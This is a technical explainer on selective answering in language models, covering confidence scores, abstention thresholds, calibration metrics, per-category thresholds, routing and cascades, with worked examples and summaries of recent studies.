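# Selective answering in AI systems: setting abstention thresholds by type of question

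## What selective answering is and how it is measured

Selective answering is the practice of letting an automated system answer some questions and abstain on the rest, according to a rule that its operators set in advance. When the system abstains, the person asking may see "I don't know", or the question may go to another system or a human expert. Most current work concerns language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by tone. Abstention reduces the number of wrong answers that reach people without requiring a better model, but it also leaves unanswered some questions that the model would have got right.

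Each answer has a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The operator picks a threshold, t. If the score is at least t, the system answers; otherwise it abstains.

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed an early form of selective answering, the "reject option" for pattern-recognition machines. He showed that, if the probabilities are known, a confidence threshold gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a general theory of this trade-off in 2010. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks and gave a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with a stated probability.

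### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a model has answered ten questions and someone has checked every answer.

| Question | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | right |
| 3 | 0.91 | right |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.83 | right |
| 6 | 0.76 | right |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.62 | right |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong |

Coverage and selective risk describe how a threshold affects this list. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered questions.

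$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{questions asked}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answers given}}$$

At a threshold of 0.80, the system answers questions 1 to 5 and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. At 0.60, it also answers questions 6 to 8 and gets one of those wrong. It now has two errors in eight answers, so coverage rises to 80% and selective risk to 25%.

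Repeating this calculation for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, selective risk is zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% with the confident mistake on question 4, falls to 17% at 60% coverage, and ends at 40%, the ordinary error rate, when the system answers everything. With thousands of questions the curve is mostly smooth, and it rises from left to right if the confidence score is useful. With the questions in this example, a perfect score would keep selective risk at zero until the system had answered all six that it gets right, while a worthless score would leave it at about 40% throughout. Changing the threshold only moves the system to another point on the same curve, so lowering the curve takes a better confidence score or a more accurate model.

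### Where the confidence score comes from

Researchers mostly use three kinds of score.

- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. It works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are closed.
- **Token probabilities** are the probabilities that the model assigned to the word fragments (tokens) of its answer as it generated them, usually averaged. Access is the difficulty: Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could compute this score for only one of the three models in their main comparison.
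- **Agreement among repeated samples** is the share of answers that match in meaning when the model answers the same question several times. It misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

A variant of the token method is to show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the token "True". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) uses this variant as its baseline.

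### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. A score is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers in the table above form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has higher confidence in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83.

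Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which questions to answer. Any threshold up to 0.80 releases all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones, and any higher threshold releases none. Model B assigns 60% confidence to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 releases all 80 right answers and none of the wrong ones.

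The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the N answers into B bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin b, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. If the ten questions are split at a confidence of 0.80, the upper five have an average confidence of 0.91 and are right 80% of the time. The lower five average 0.61 and are right 40% of the time. The ECE is 0.16, and all of it comes from overconfidence. The ECE depends on where the analyst cuts the bins, which makes it unreliable on small samples.

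The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score for the ten questions is 0.197, and the single mistake made at 0.88 confidence accounts for almost two fifths of that. Because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, it can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a threshold. For example, Model A has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.160, while Model B has an ECE of 0.42, an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0.178. Model A has the better Brier score, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance and Model B's separates them perfectly.

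The same split appears in real data. Terven and colleagues took the confidence scores of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on trivia questions and recalibrated them with a curve fitted to 500 other questions. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, but AUROC stayed at 0.779 because recalibration changed the scores without changing their order. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage dropped from 71.0% to 20.2% and the error rate among released answers from 35.7% to 23.0%, because the same thresholds now corresponded to more cautious points on the same risk-coverage curve. To get a better curve, the researchers had to train a separate selector to judge the answers. That raised AUROC to 0.852, and at the same two thresholds the system answered more questions (30.9%) with a lower error rate (14.5%) than with recalibration alone.

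### How well language models abstain

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes discrimination in language models as generally weak to moderate and overconfidence as common, with mixed evidence on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. These weaknesses are partly due to how developers train and test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing is the best policy. In experiments reported in *KARL* (2026), training with this kind of right-or-wrong reward suppressed abstention completely.

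Some newer tests penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics to 36 models, told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly, and scored each model by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easily mistaken for selective risk. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions. This rate was 81% for GPT-5 and only 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku 16%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, these figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the questions it answered and Haiku on about 58%. Haiku answered far fewer questions, but the answers it gave were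 no more reliable.

A year later the leading models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removes questions that had become too easy, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly, a selective risk of roughly 7% at a coverage a little above 60%. But a low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is capable. On the earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

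When two models know equally much, the one that abstains more makes fewer errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama abstained far more often and gave false descriptions of 30.0% of the entities, compared with Gemma's 58.7%. However, a model that abstains more may not be abstaining on the right questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested smaller open models on invented concepts and found that those that abstained most also tended to abstain more on real concepts. This suggests a general reluctance to answer at least as much as an ability to recognize invented concepts.

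*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain more when the correct answer is missing. Eight current models answered 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, each with an option to abstain, and then answered them again with the correct option replaced by a false one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. Some of the abstentions with the correct option present were reasonable, since a model that does not know the answer does well to abstain even when the answer is listed. ChatGPT Astra also had the highest accuracy on the questions it did answer. Other models generated the questions from papers and no expert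 reviewed them, so some options marked correct may be wrong. Even so, abstention differed far more between models than it did when the correct answer was removed, so an abstention rate mostly reflects which model someone is using.

Longer reasoning before the answer has no consistent effect on abstention either. Earlier work found that it makes models abstain less. In *HalluHard* (2026), the effect differed in direction between the DeepSeek and GPT families, and GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without.

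### Announcing a payoff for abstaining

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. The I-CALM prompt of Zong and colleagues asks the model to state its confidence, lists five principles about truthfulness and evidence, and announces a payoff: 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one, and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model that maximised its expected points would answer only if its probability p of being right satisfied

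$$p - (1-p) \ge 0.4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 0.7.$$

After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one. On PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini without special instructions answered 97% of the questions and was wrong on 53% of those. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and was wrong on 36% of those. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

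The fair comparison for the prompt is a plain threshold on stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. Both can be scored by the share of mistakes they withhold minus the share of right answers they withhold. On this score, Zong and colleagues report that the prompt did better than the threshold by an average of 28.7% across three models. It did about 8% worse on GPT-5 mini, 16% better on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 78% better on Llama-3-8B, the oldest of the three.

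Removing any part of the prompt changed GPT-5 mini's results. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and the error rate among answers to 43%; without the request for stated confidence, coverage fell to 25%. But the model did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have stopped it from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, yet the error rate among its answers hardly changed (41.8% before, 42.5% after). When abstaining earned 40 points, more than any right answer could, the model still answered 68% of the questions to which it had the right answer. Announcing payoffs makes a model more cautious but does not set a threshold, at 0.7 or any other value, so the operator has to measure the coverage and error rate that result.

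### One threshold for a mixed stream

All of these figures are averages over whatever questions the tester included. Terven and colleagues fitted their calibration on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then applied the same filter unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. At a threshold of 0.65, a well-calibrated system should be wrong on at most 35% of the answers it releases. On TriviaQA, the filter released answers to 40.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, it released answers to 21.2% of the questions, and 63.2% of those were wrong. The automatic grading was strict and rejected some valid answers on both sets, so the true error rates are lower, but strictness is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

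Pooling the two sets, 2,000 trivia questions and 500 search questions, gives a selective risk of about 28%. An operator who watched only that number would think the system was within its limit, even though most of its answers to search questions were wrong. A higher threshold for all questions would protect people asking search questions, but it would also withhold trivia answers that were mostly correct. The alternative is a separate threshold for each category of question, which requires deciding how to choose the categories and how much evidence each one needs before anyone can rely on its threshold.

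## How questions are sorted into categories and where they are sent

When each category has its own threshold, the system handles every question in the same order. It assigns the question to a category, generates an answer, computes a confidence score and compares it with the threshold for that category. A question whose answer falls short goes to a stronger model, a document search, the user or a member of staff. With c(x) for the category of question x and s(x) for the confidence score of its answer, the rule is

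$$\text{answer } x \text{ if } s(x) \ge t_{c(x)}, \text{ otherwise send it on.}$$

Suppose a hospital sets a confidence threshold of 0.70 for cardiology and 0.90 for paediatrics. The system will release an answer with a confidence of 0.80 if it has filed the question under cardiology, but will withhold it under paediatrics. Filing a paediatrics question under cardiology can therefore release an answer that the hospital meant to withhold.

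### Where categories come from

Some questions already have a label when they reach the model. For example, a prescription request includes the name of a drug, and a referral includes a department. A language model can label the rest. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, used GPT-3.5 to sort multiple-choice medical questions by specialty. A single prompt produced the right specialty for 73% to 80% of the questions, depending on the wording. The researchers then ran five prompts and labelled a question only if enough of the results matched. When they required three matching results, 89% of the questions received a label, and 90.8% of those labels were right. When they required all five to match, accuracy rose to 97.8%, but only 49% of the questions received a label. Labelling is therefore a kind of selective answering too, and the operator has to decide how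 to handle questions without a label, for which the cautious choice is the strictest threshold.

An operator with enough labelled examples can train a classifier instead. Barrak, Fourati and colleagues (2025) trained one in *CARGO* to sort prompts into coding, mathematics, reasoning, summarisation and creative writing, and it correctly sorted 96% of held-out prompts. Each kind of prompt came from its own public datasets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of a dataset as well as the type of task. Questions from real users would probably be harder to sort.

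Clustering needs no labels. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm such as k-means then divides the questions into a chosen number of clusters, and each new question joins the cluster whose centre is nearest.

A category is useful only if the system can assign a question to it before anyone has checked the answer. The system can't use "questions the model gets wrong", though it would be the ideal category, because nobody knows which questions those are in time. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes this a formal condition. It allows a case to belong to a group partly or with some probability, as long as the learner can determine that membership when it makes the prediction.

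Categories should also differ in how often the model is wrong at a given confidence. If answers with a confidence of 0.80 are equally likely to be right in two categories, the categories can share a threshold, and splitting them only leaves less data for each. The number of labelled cases limits how finely questions can be divided. *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) describes Avengers-Pro, a system that chooses among eight models using 60 clusters. It learned from about 1,800 labelled questions, or 30 per cluster. With so few, chance alone can shift a cluster's measured accuracy by about nine percentage points. Avengers-Pro reduces this problem by combining the scores from the four clusters nearest to each question.

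### Questions that belong to several categories

A question about a child's heart murmur belongs to both cardiology and paediatrics. Yan and colleagues tried to handle such cases by assigning several specialties to one question. A medical expert labelled 300 questions with every specialty that applied, and three medical students each labelled 100 of them as a check. The researchers used 200 questions for calibration and 100 for testing.

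Researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a single specialty 20 times per question and recorded how often each one came up. If cardiology came up in 14 of the 20 replies, its frequency was 0.70 and its "non-conformity" score was 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. They set a cut-off at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, aiming for a 10% error rate, and assigned each test question every specialty that scored below it. This method adapts conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to build sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

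The results fell well short of the target. The procedure was right on 69% of the specialties it assigned, but it found only 52% of those the expert had listed. It matched the expert's full list on 24 of the 100 questions. It assigned an average of 1.55 specialties per question. These figures imply that a typical question had about two specialties and the procedure found one of them.

The design explains part of the shortfall. Each reply named only one specialty, so a secondary specialty could enter the list only if the replies differed and at least one named it. The standard guarantee of conformal prediction also does not apply. It holds for one right label per question and a cut-off set from the scores of right labels, but Yan and colleagues describe setting the cut-off from all the scores.

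Even with a complete list of specialties, the system needs a rule for choosing a threshold when a question belongs to more than one. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) calculates one threshold per group and applies the most conservative where groups overlap. In the hospital example, the threshold for the question about the child's heart would be 0.90, but it would be only 0.70 if the labelling step missed paediatrics.

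The conservative rule for overlapping categories is safe in conformal prediction, because enlarging a set of possible answers never makes it less likely to contain the right one. In selective answering, the rule can raise a category's error rate. For example, if the model is unusually accurate on cardiology questions that also count as paediatrics, withholding more of them raises the error rate among the remaining cardiology answers. The operator therefore has to measure each category's error rate with the rule in place.

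*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) replaces the conservative rule with a single fitted formula. The formula adds an amount to the threshold for each group a case belongs to, and a case can belong partly to a group, such as 70% to cardiology. The method produces sets of possible answers, so an operator would have to adapt it before using it to decide when to abstain.

### What a wrong category does to a threshold

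Suppose a system receives 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and the operator wants at most 5% of released answers in each category to be wrong. Based on tests with correctly sorted questions, the operator sets the threshold at 0.60 for easy questions and 0.90 for hard ones. In use, the classifier files 10% of the hard questions as easy, and the system's confidence and accuracy on these are similar to those on other hard questions.

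| Filed as easy | Questions | Answers released | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 1,000 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| Hard questions, misfiled | 100 | 80 | 32 | 40.0% |
| Total | 1,100 | 980 | 68 | 6.9% |

Answers to the misfiled questions make up 8% of those released under the easy threshold but nearly half of the errors. The category now misses its target, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. If the threshold of 0.90 releases answers to 30% of hard questions, with 4% of those answers wrong, it would have released 30 answers to the same 100 questions, with about one error.

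The damage from misfiling depends on the mix of questions as well as on the classifier. With 5,000 hard questions and the same 10% filing error, 500 would land in the easy category and raise that category's selective risk to 15%. The classifier's precision, the share of questions filed under a category that belong there, is the measure to watch. The CARGO classifier was 96% accurate overall, but its precision for creative writing was 88%, so about one in eight of the prompts it filed there belonged elsewhere.

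Operators can catch this problem by sorting the calibration questions with the same classifier they use for live ones. The calibration set then includes the misfiled questions, so operators measure the 6.9% error rate and know to raise the threshold. The higher threshold lowers coverage for questions that really are easy. If experts sort the calibration questions and software sorts the live ones, tests will show a 4% error rate while users get 6.9%. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) treats a related case, in which some of the calibration data come from another source and nobody knows which. It finds that conformal prediction can then be misleading, and separate thresholds cannot help because they require knowing which source each data point came from.

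### Where unanswered questions go

Where a question should be sent depends on why the model's confidence is low. If the question is ambiguous, a stronger model may only guess better at what the user meant. A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs a model to answer if it can reliably give exactly one distinct answer across the plausible readings of the question, and to abstain if it cannot reliably answer any of them. That leaves clarification for questions where different readings lead to different answers.

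Some questions are clear, but the model lacks information it needs to answer them. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), the model writes down what information is missing and then chooses where to look for it. It searches documents for objective information, such as a dosage limit, and asks the user about matters of personal choice. Either way, the system produces a new answer with a new confidence score, and a threshold chosen for answers written without the extra information may not suit the new score.

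A system can have a separate threshold for asking for clarification. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), the system asks when a measure of uncertainty exceeds a level that the researchers chose on validation data and kept fixed for the test. They compared this policy with always asking and never asking, and measured how often the final answer was right and how often the system asked. The frequency of asking matters because few people would put up with a system that questions them every time, even if it were accurate.

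Questions that the system can't resolve can go to a person chosen by category, such as a pharmacist for a question about a drug interaction or a cardiologist for one about a heart rhythm. Staff time is usually the scarcest resource, so many designs try a stronger model before involving a person.

### Passing hard questions to a stronger model

A cascade runs a small model on every question and calls a larger one only when the small model's answer looks unreliable. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested such a system on 75,000 search queries from a photo-management product. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture. The small model had 4 billion parameters and took 47 milliseconds per call; the large one had 12 billion and took 142 milliseconds.

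UCCI measures confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. Kotte used 22,500 queries to convert this gap into a probability of error with isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never reverses the order of the scores. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte then used another 15,000 queries to find the cheapest threshold that met an accuracy target, and the remaining 37,500 for testing.

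The target was an F1 score of 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented details. The small model alone scored 0.847 and the large model alone scored 0.932. If one call to the small model costs 1 unit, a call to the large model costs 3.02. Kotte reports that the cascade costs an average of 2.08 units per query, 31% less than using the large model for everything.

That figure charges an escalated query only for the large model, although the small model has to write its answer before the system can judge it. The reported cost implies that the system escalated about 53% of queries. Counting both calls, the cost is

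$$1 + 0.535 \times 3.02 \approx 2.61,$$

and the saving shrinks to about 13%. UCCI still costs less than the three other cascades in the comparison, because the same correction raises their costs too. A cascade that uses the entropy of the tokens as its signal would save only about 2%.

Calibration probably contributed less to this result than Kotte suggests, because it does not reorder the queries. It is more useful with several categories, because fitting a separate curve for each can put their scores on a common scale. Kotte fitted one curve for all queries, even though the large model's F1 advantage was 18 percentage points for camera and lens names and 2 for focal lengths.

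### Choosing a model by category

A router chooses a model before any model answers, which avoids paying for an answer that the system then discards. The router CARGO chooses among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perplexity Sonar. To build it, Barrak and colleagues collected about 5,800 prompts, had all four models respond, and used language models to judge the responses in pairs. They then trained a regression model to predict each model's score from the prompt. If the top two predicted scores differ by less than a set gap, a separate classifier chooses between those two models.

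Barrak and colleagues built one version for all prompts and another with a separate regression model for each of the five categories. Accuracy here means choosing the model whose response the judges ranked first, not giving a right answer. With a gap of 0.13, the general version was 76.0% accurate, while the category versions ranged from 67.3% for creative writing to 84.9% for coding. Weighted by the number of prompts in each category, the category versions average about 75%, so dividing the prompts brought no overall gain. It also saved no work, since both versions called the second classifier on about 94% of prompts. But the researchers used the same gap for every category, so this comparison does not test separate thresholds.

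Other routers estimate each model's error rate within clusters. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, form the clusters from a large set of unlabelled prompts and then run every candidate model on a small labelled validation set. A new question in cluster k goes to the model m with the lowest value of

$$\widehat{\text{error}}_k(m) + \lambda \cdot \text{cost}(m),$$

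where λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money. Adding a new model requires only running it on the validation set. The researchers also prove a limit on how much worse this rule can be than an ideal router. The limit depends on the gap between a model's average error in a cluster and its chance of error on the particular question. Clusters that mix easy and hard questions therefore give poor guidance, even when all the questions are on the same subject.

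Grouping questions by difficulty also worked slightly better than grouping them by text when the questions were unfamiliar. Jitkrittum and colleagues built routers from chatbot conversations and applied them to benchmark questions. Clusters based on seven yes-or-no attributes related to difficulty reached a peak accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 54.5% for clusters based on the text. Only the difficulty-based router matched the best single model.

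Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, combine a router with a cascade and count the cost of both calls for each escalated question. On 201 telecommunications mathematics problems, their system was 67.4% accurate, about the same as the strong model it escalates to (67.3%), and took 26% less time per token. Removing the clusters raised the cost without significantly changing accuracy. The system decides which answers to escalate using a small model trained to predict whether an answer is right. On the telecommunications mathematics problems, this was not significantly better than escalating the same number of answers at random. It was better than random on telecommunications knowledge and competition mathematics, though escalating the longest answers worked as well on competition mathematics.

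Clusters mostly capture broad differences between subjects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routers in *LLMRouterBench* and found that the leading ones, including a simple cluster-based router, performed about equally well. Several of the ten, including a commercial router, did not reliably beat the best single model. The leading routers did almost as well as assigning each dataset the model that performs best on it, which suggests that they gain mainly by telling subjects apart, such as mathematics and code. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 candidate models could answer, the cluster-based router picked a model with the right answer only 24.6% of the time. A category can show how a model usually performs on a subject, but the system still needs a confidence score to find the hard questions within that subject.

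## How much the quality of a model's confidence differs between subjects

Confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested this in six groups of subjects with 33 language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. The 1,500 questions, 250 per group, came from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Cacioli prompted the models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then measured the separation for each model in each group as an AUROC.

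| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The top and bottom of this ordering are reliable, but the middle is less certain. Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, and the applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first every time. Formal reasoning and science each finished in the bottom two in more than 90% of the redraws. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the applied group was significantly ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other two groups differed significantly.

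Difficulty does not explain the ordering, since the models were least accurate on the applied questions (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%). Cacioli suggests that applied answers often depend on whether a model has learned a specific fact, while a formal problem allows plausible steps towards a wrong answer. The atlas does not test this explanation.

A category whose confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones can still need a stricter threshold. The applied group has an AUROC of 0.75, but a system would have to withhold nearly half of its applied answers to bring their error rate down to 8%, which is the humanities error rate when the system answers every question. This estimate assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width.

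### The profile of a single model

An operator usually deploys one model, and for one model the differences can look much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485, about chance, on science. Its overall AUROC of 0.712 did not reveal the low science figure. However, its run stopped after 981 questions, and it got only 7 of 171 science questions wrong, so the science figure depends on the confidence it stated for those seven answers.

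Cacioli gives a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 for that figure and concludes that the gap between the two subjects is not sampling noise. The interval is probably much too narrow. An AUROC of 0.485 would result if all seven wrong answers and 97% of the right ones had the model's highest confidence. The intervals come from resampling the same answers, and in that case resampling the seven wrong ones would show no variation in their confidence. Yet even if a third of the model's science errors normally had lower confidence, about one in 17 samples of seven errors would include none of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the widest spread of the 33 models, and the most extreme result in a large set is usually partly due to chance.

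Errors are scarce throughout the atlas, with a median of 20 for each combination of model and subject group. Of the 198 combinations, 28 have fewer than ten errors. The median 95% interval for an AUROC is 0.20 wide, about twice the difference between the average AUROCs for applied questions and formal reasoning.

Cacioli tested whether each model's pattern across the six groups was stable by splitting the questions into random halves and correlating the six AUROCs from one half with those from the other. A stable pattern would give a correlation near 1, but the median was only about 0.16, so the profile of any one model is mostly unreliable. However, the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between halves, and the average advantage of applied questions over formal reasoning and science appeared in both halves of all 50 splits, so the ordering across many models is reliable.

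A model's AUROC for a subject can change a lot between runs when it makes few errors in that subject. Cacioli gave GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the same 598 questions twice, three months apart. For 98.5% of the questions, the model was right both times or wrong both times, but its AUROC for science rose from 0.555 to 0.709. It made only three science errors in the first run and four in the second.

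Cacioli also compared how the AUROC for each subject varied from model to model, and found that subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups. An operator therefore cannot use the average for applied questions to predict how well confidence will work in medicine or law.

Data handling can also create false differences between subjects. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance. The model often failed to state its confidence in a readable form, and in 980 of 1,500 cases the software entered a confidence of 50 instead. The AUROC on the remaining 518 answers was 0.800. The share of missing values ranged from 59% to 74% between subject groups, so the same mistake could make one category look worse than another.

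Cacioli ran the models in March and April 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. AUROC can rise from one version to the next for different reasons. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. The newer model was still almost as confident in the errors that remained. AUROC also rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Claude Opus 4.5, but in this case average confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81. Either kind of change can make an old threshold wrong, so an operator who replaces a model has to measure again.

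In a later study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and then attempted 87 of them. The AUROC of its estimates was 0.714, which is within the atlas's range. The model had chosen only problems on which it gave itself at least an even chance, which makes a high AUROC harder to achieve.

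### Trivia questions

Cacioli's other study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), used token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Four small open models (two versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA in their own words. All four are much older and smaller than today's leading models. The analysis borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Here the right answers are the signal and the wrong ones the noise. For each subject, Cacioli calculated

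$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

The ratio divides the uncertainty that the confidence score removes by the total uncertainty about whether an answer is right. It is 0 if the score removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

Science and technology had the lowest ratio of the six subjects for all four models, from 0.08 for Gemma to 0.26 for the base version of Llama. Pop culture had the highest ratio for three models and sports for the fourth, from 0.28 to 0.35. Gemma's ratio for geography was almost as low as its ratio for science. The agreement with the atlas is useful evidence because the score, the question format and the models all differed, though "science" may cover quite different material in the two sets.

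Models with higher ratios also gained more from selective answering. When the base version of Llama answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 52% to 26%. Gemma, which had the lowest overall ratio, went from 37% to 20%. Gemma still made fewer errors, but selecting questions by confidence reduced its error rate by less.

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The original automatic grader often rejected right answers that were part of a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral dropped from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. The weakness in science remained. Some grading errors remain, and they will distort the comparison between subjects if they are more common in one subject than another.

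### Clinical specialties and types of question

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 11 clinical specialties. They tested ten open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, and three from OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced these as well. Six of the specialties came from the question set that Yan and colleagues had sorted by specialty, with 145 questions in each. The confidence score was semantic entropy, which is based on agreement among repeated samples, here ten per question. These are the AUROCs for the OpenAI models in those six specialties:

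| Specialty | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Paediatrics | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Infectious diseases | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Neurology | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gastroenterology | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 was right on about 90% of the questions in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers much better in cardiology. That difference is uncertain, because 90% accuracy on 145 questions leaves only about 15 errors. In the atlas, a figure of 0.75 based on 15 errors in 150 questions had a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.89, which almost reaches the cardiology result. The two smaller models also lack GPT-4.1's advantage in cardiology. Paediatrics is the only subject in which all three models score well.

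Errors in the answer key could explain why speech-language pathology looks like by far the worst specialty. GPT-4.1 answered 31% of its questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.50. Every model in the study, whatever its size, scored between 27% and 35% there, although most did far better in other specialties. Errors in the key would also push the AUROC towards 0.5, however good the confidence scores were. When one category stands out this much, the operator should check the answers in the test set before blaming the model.

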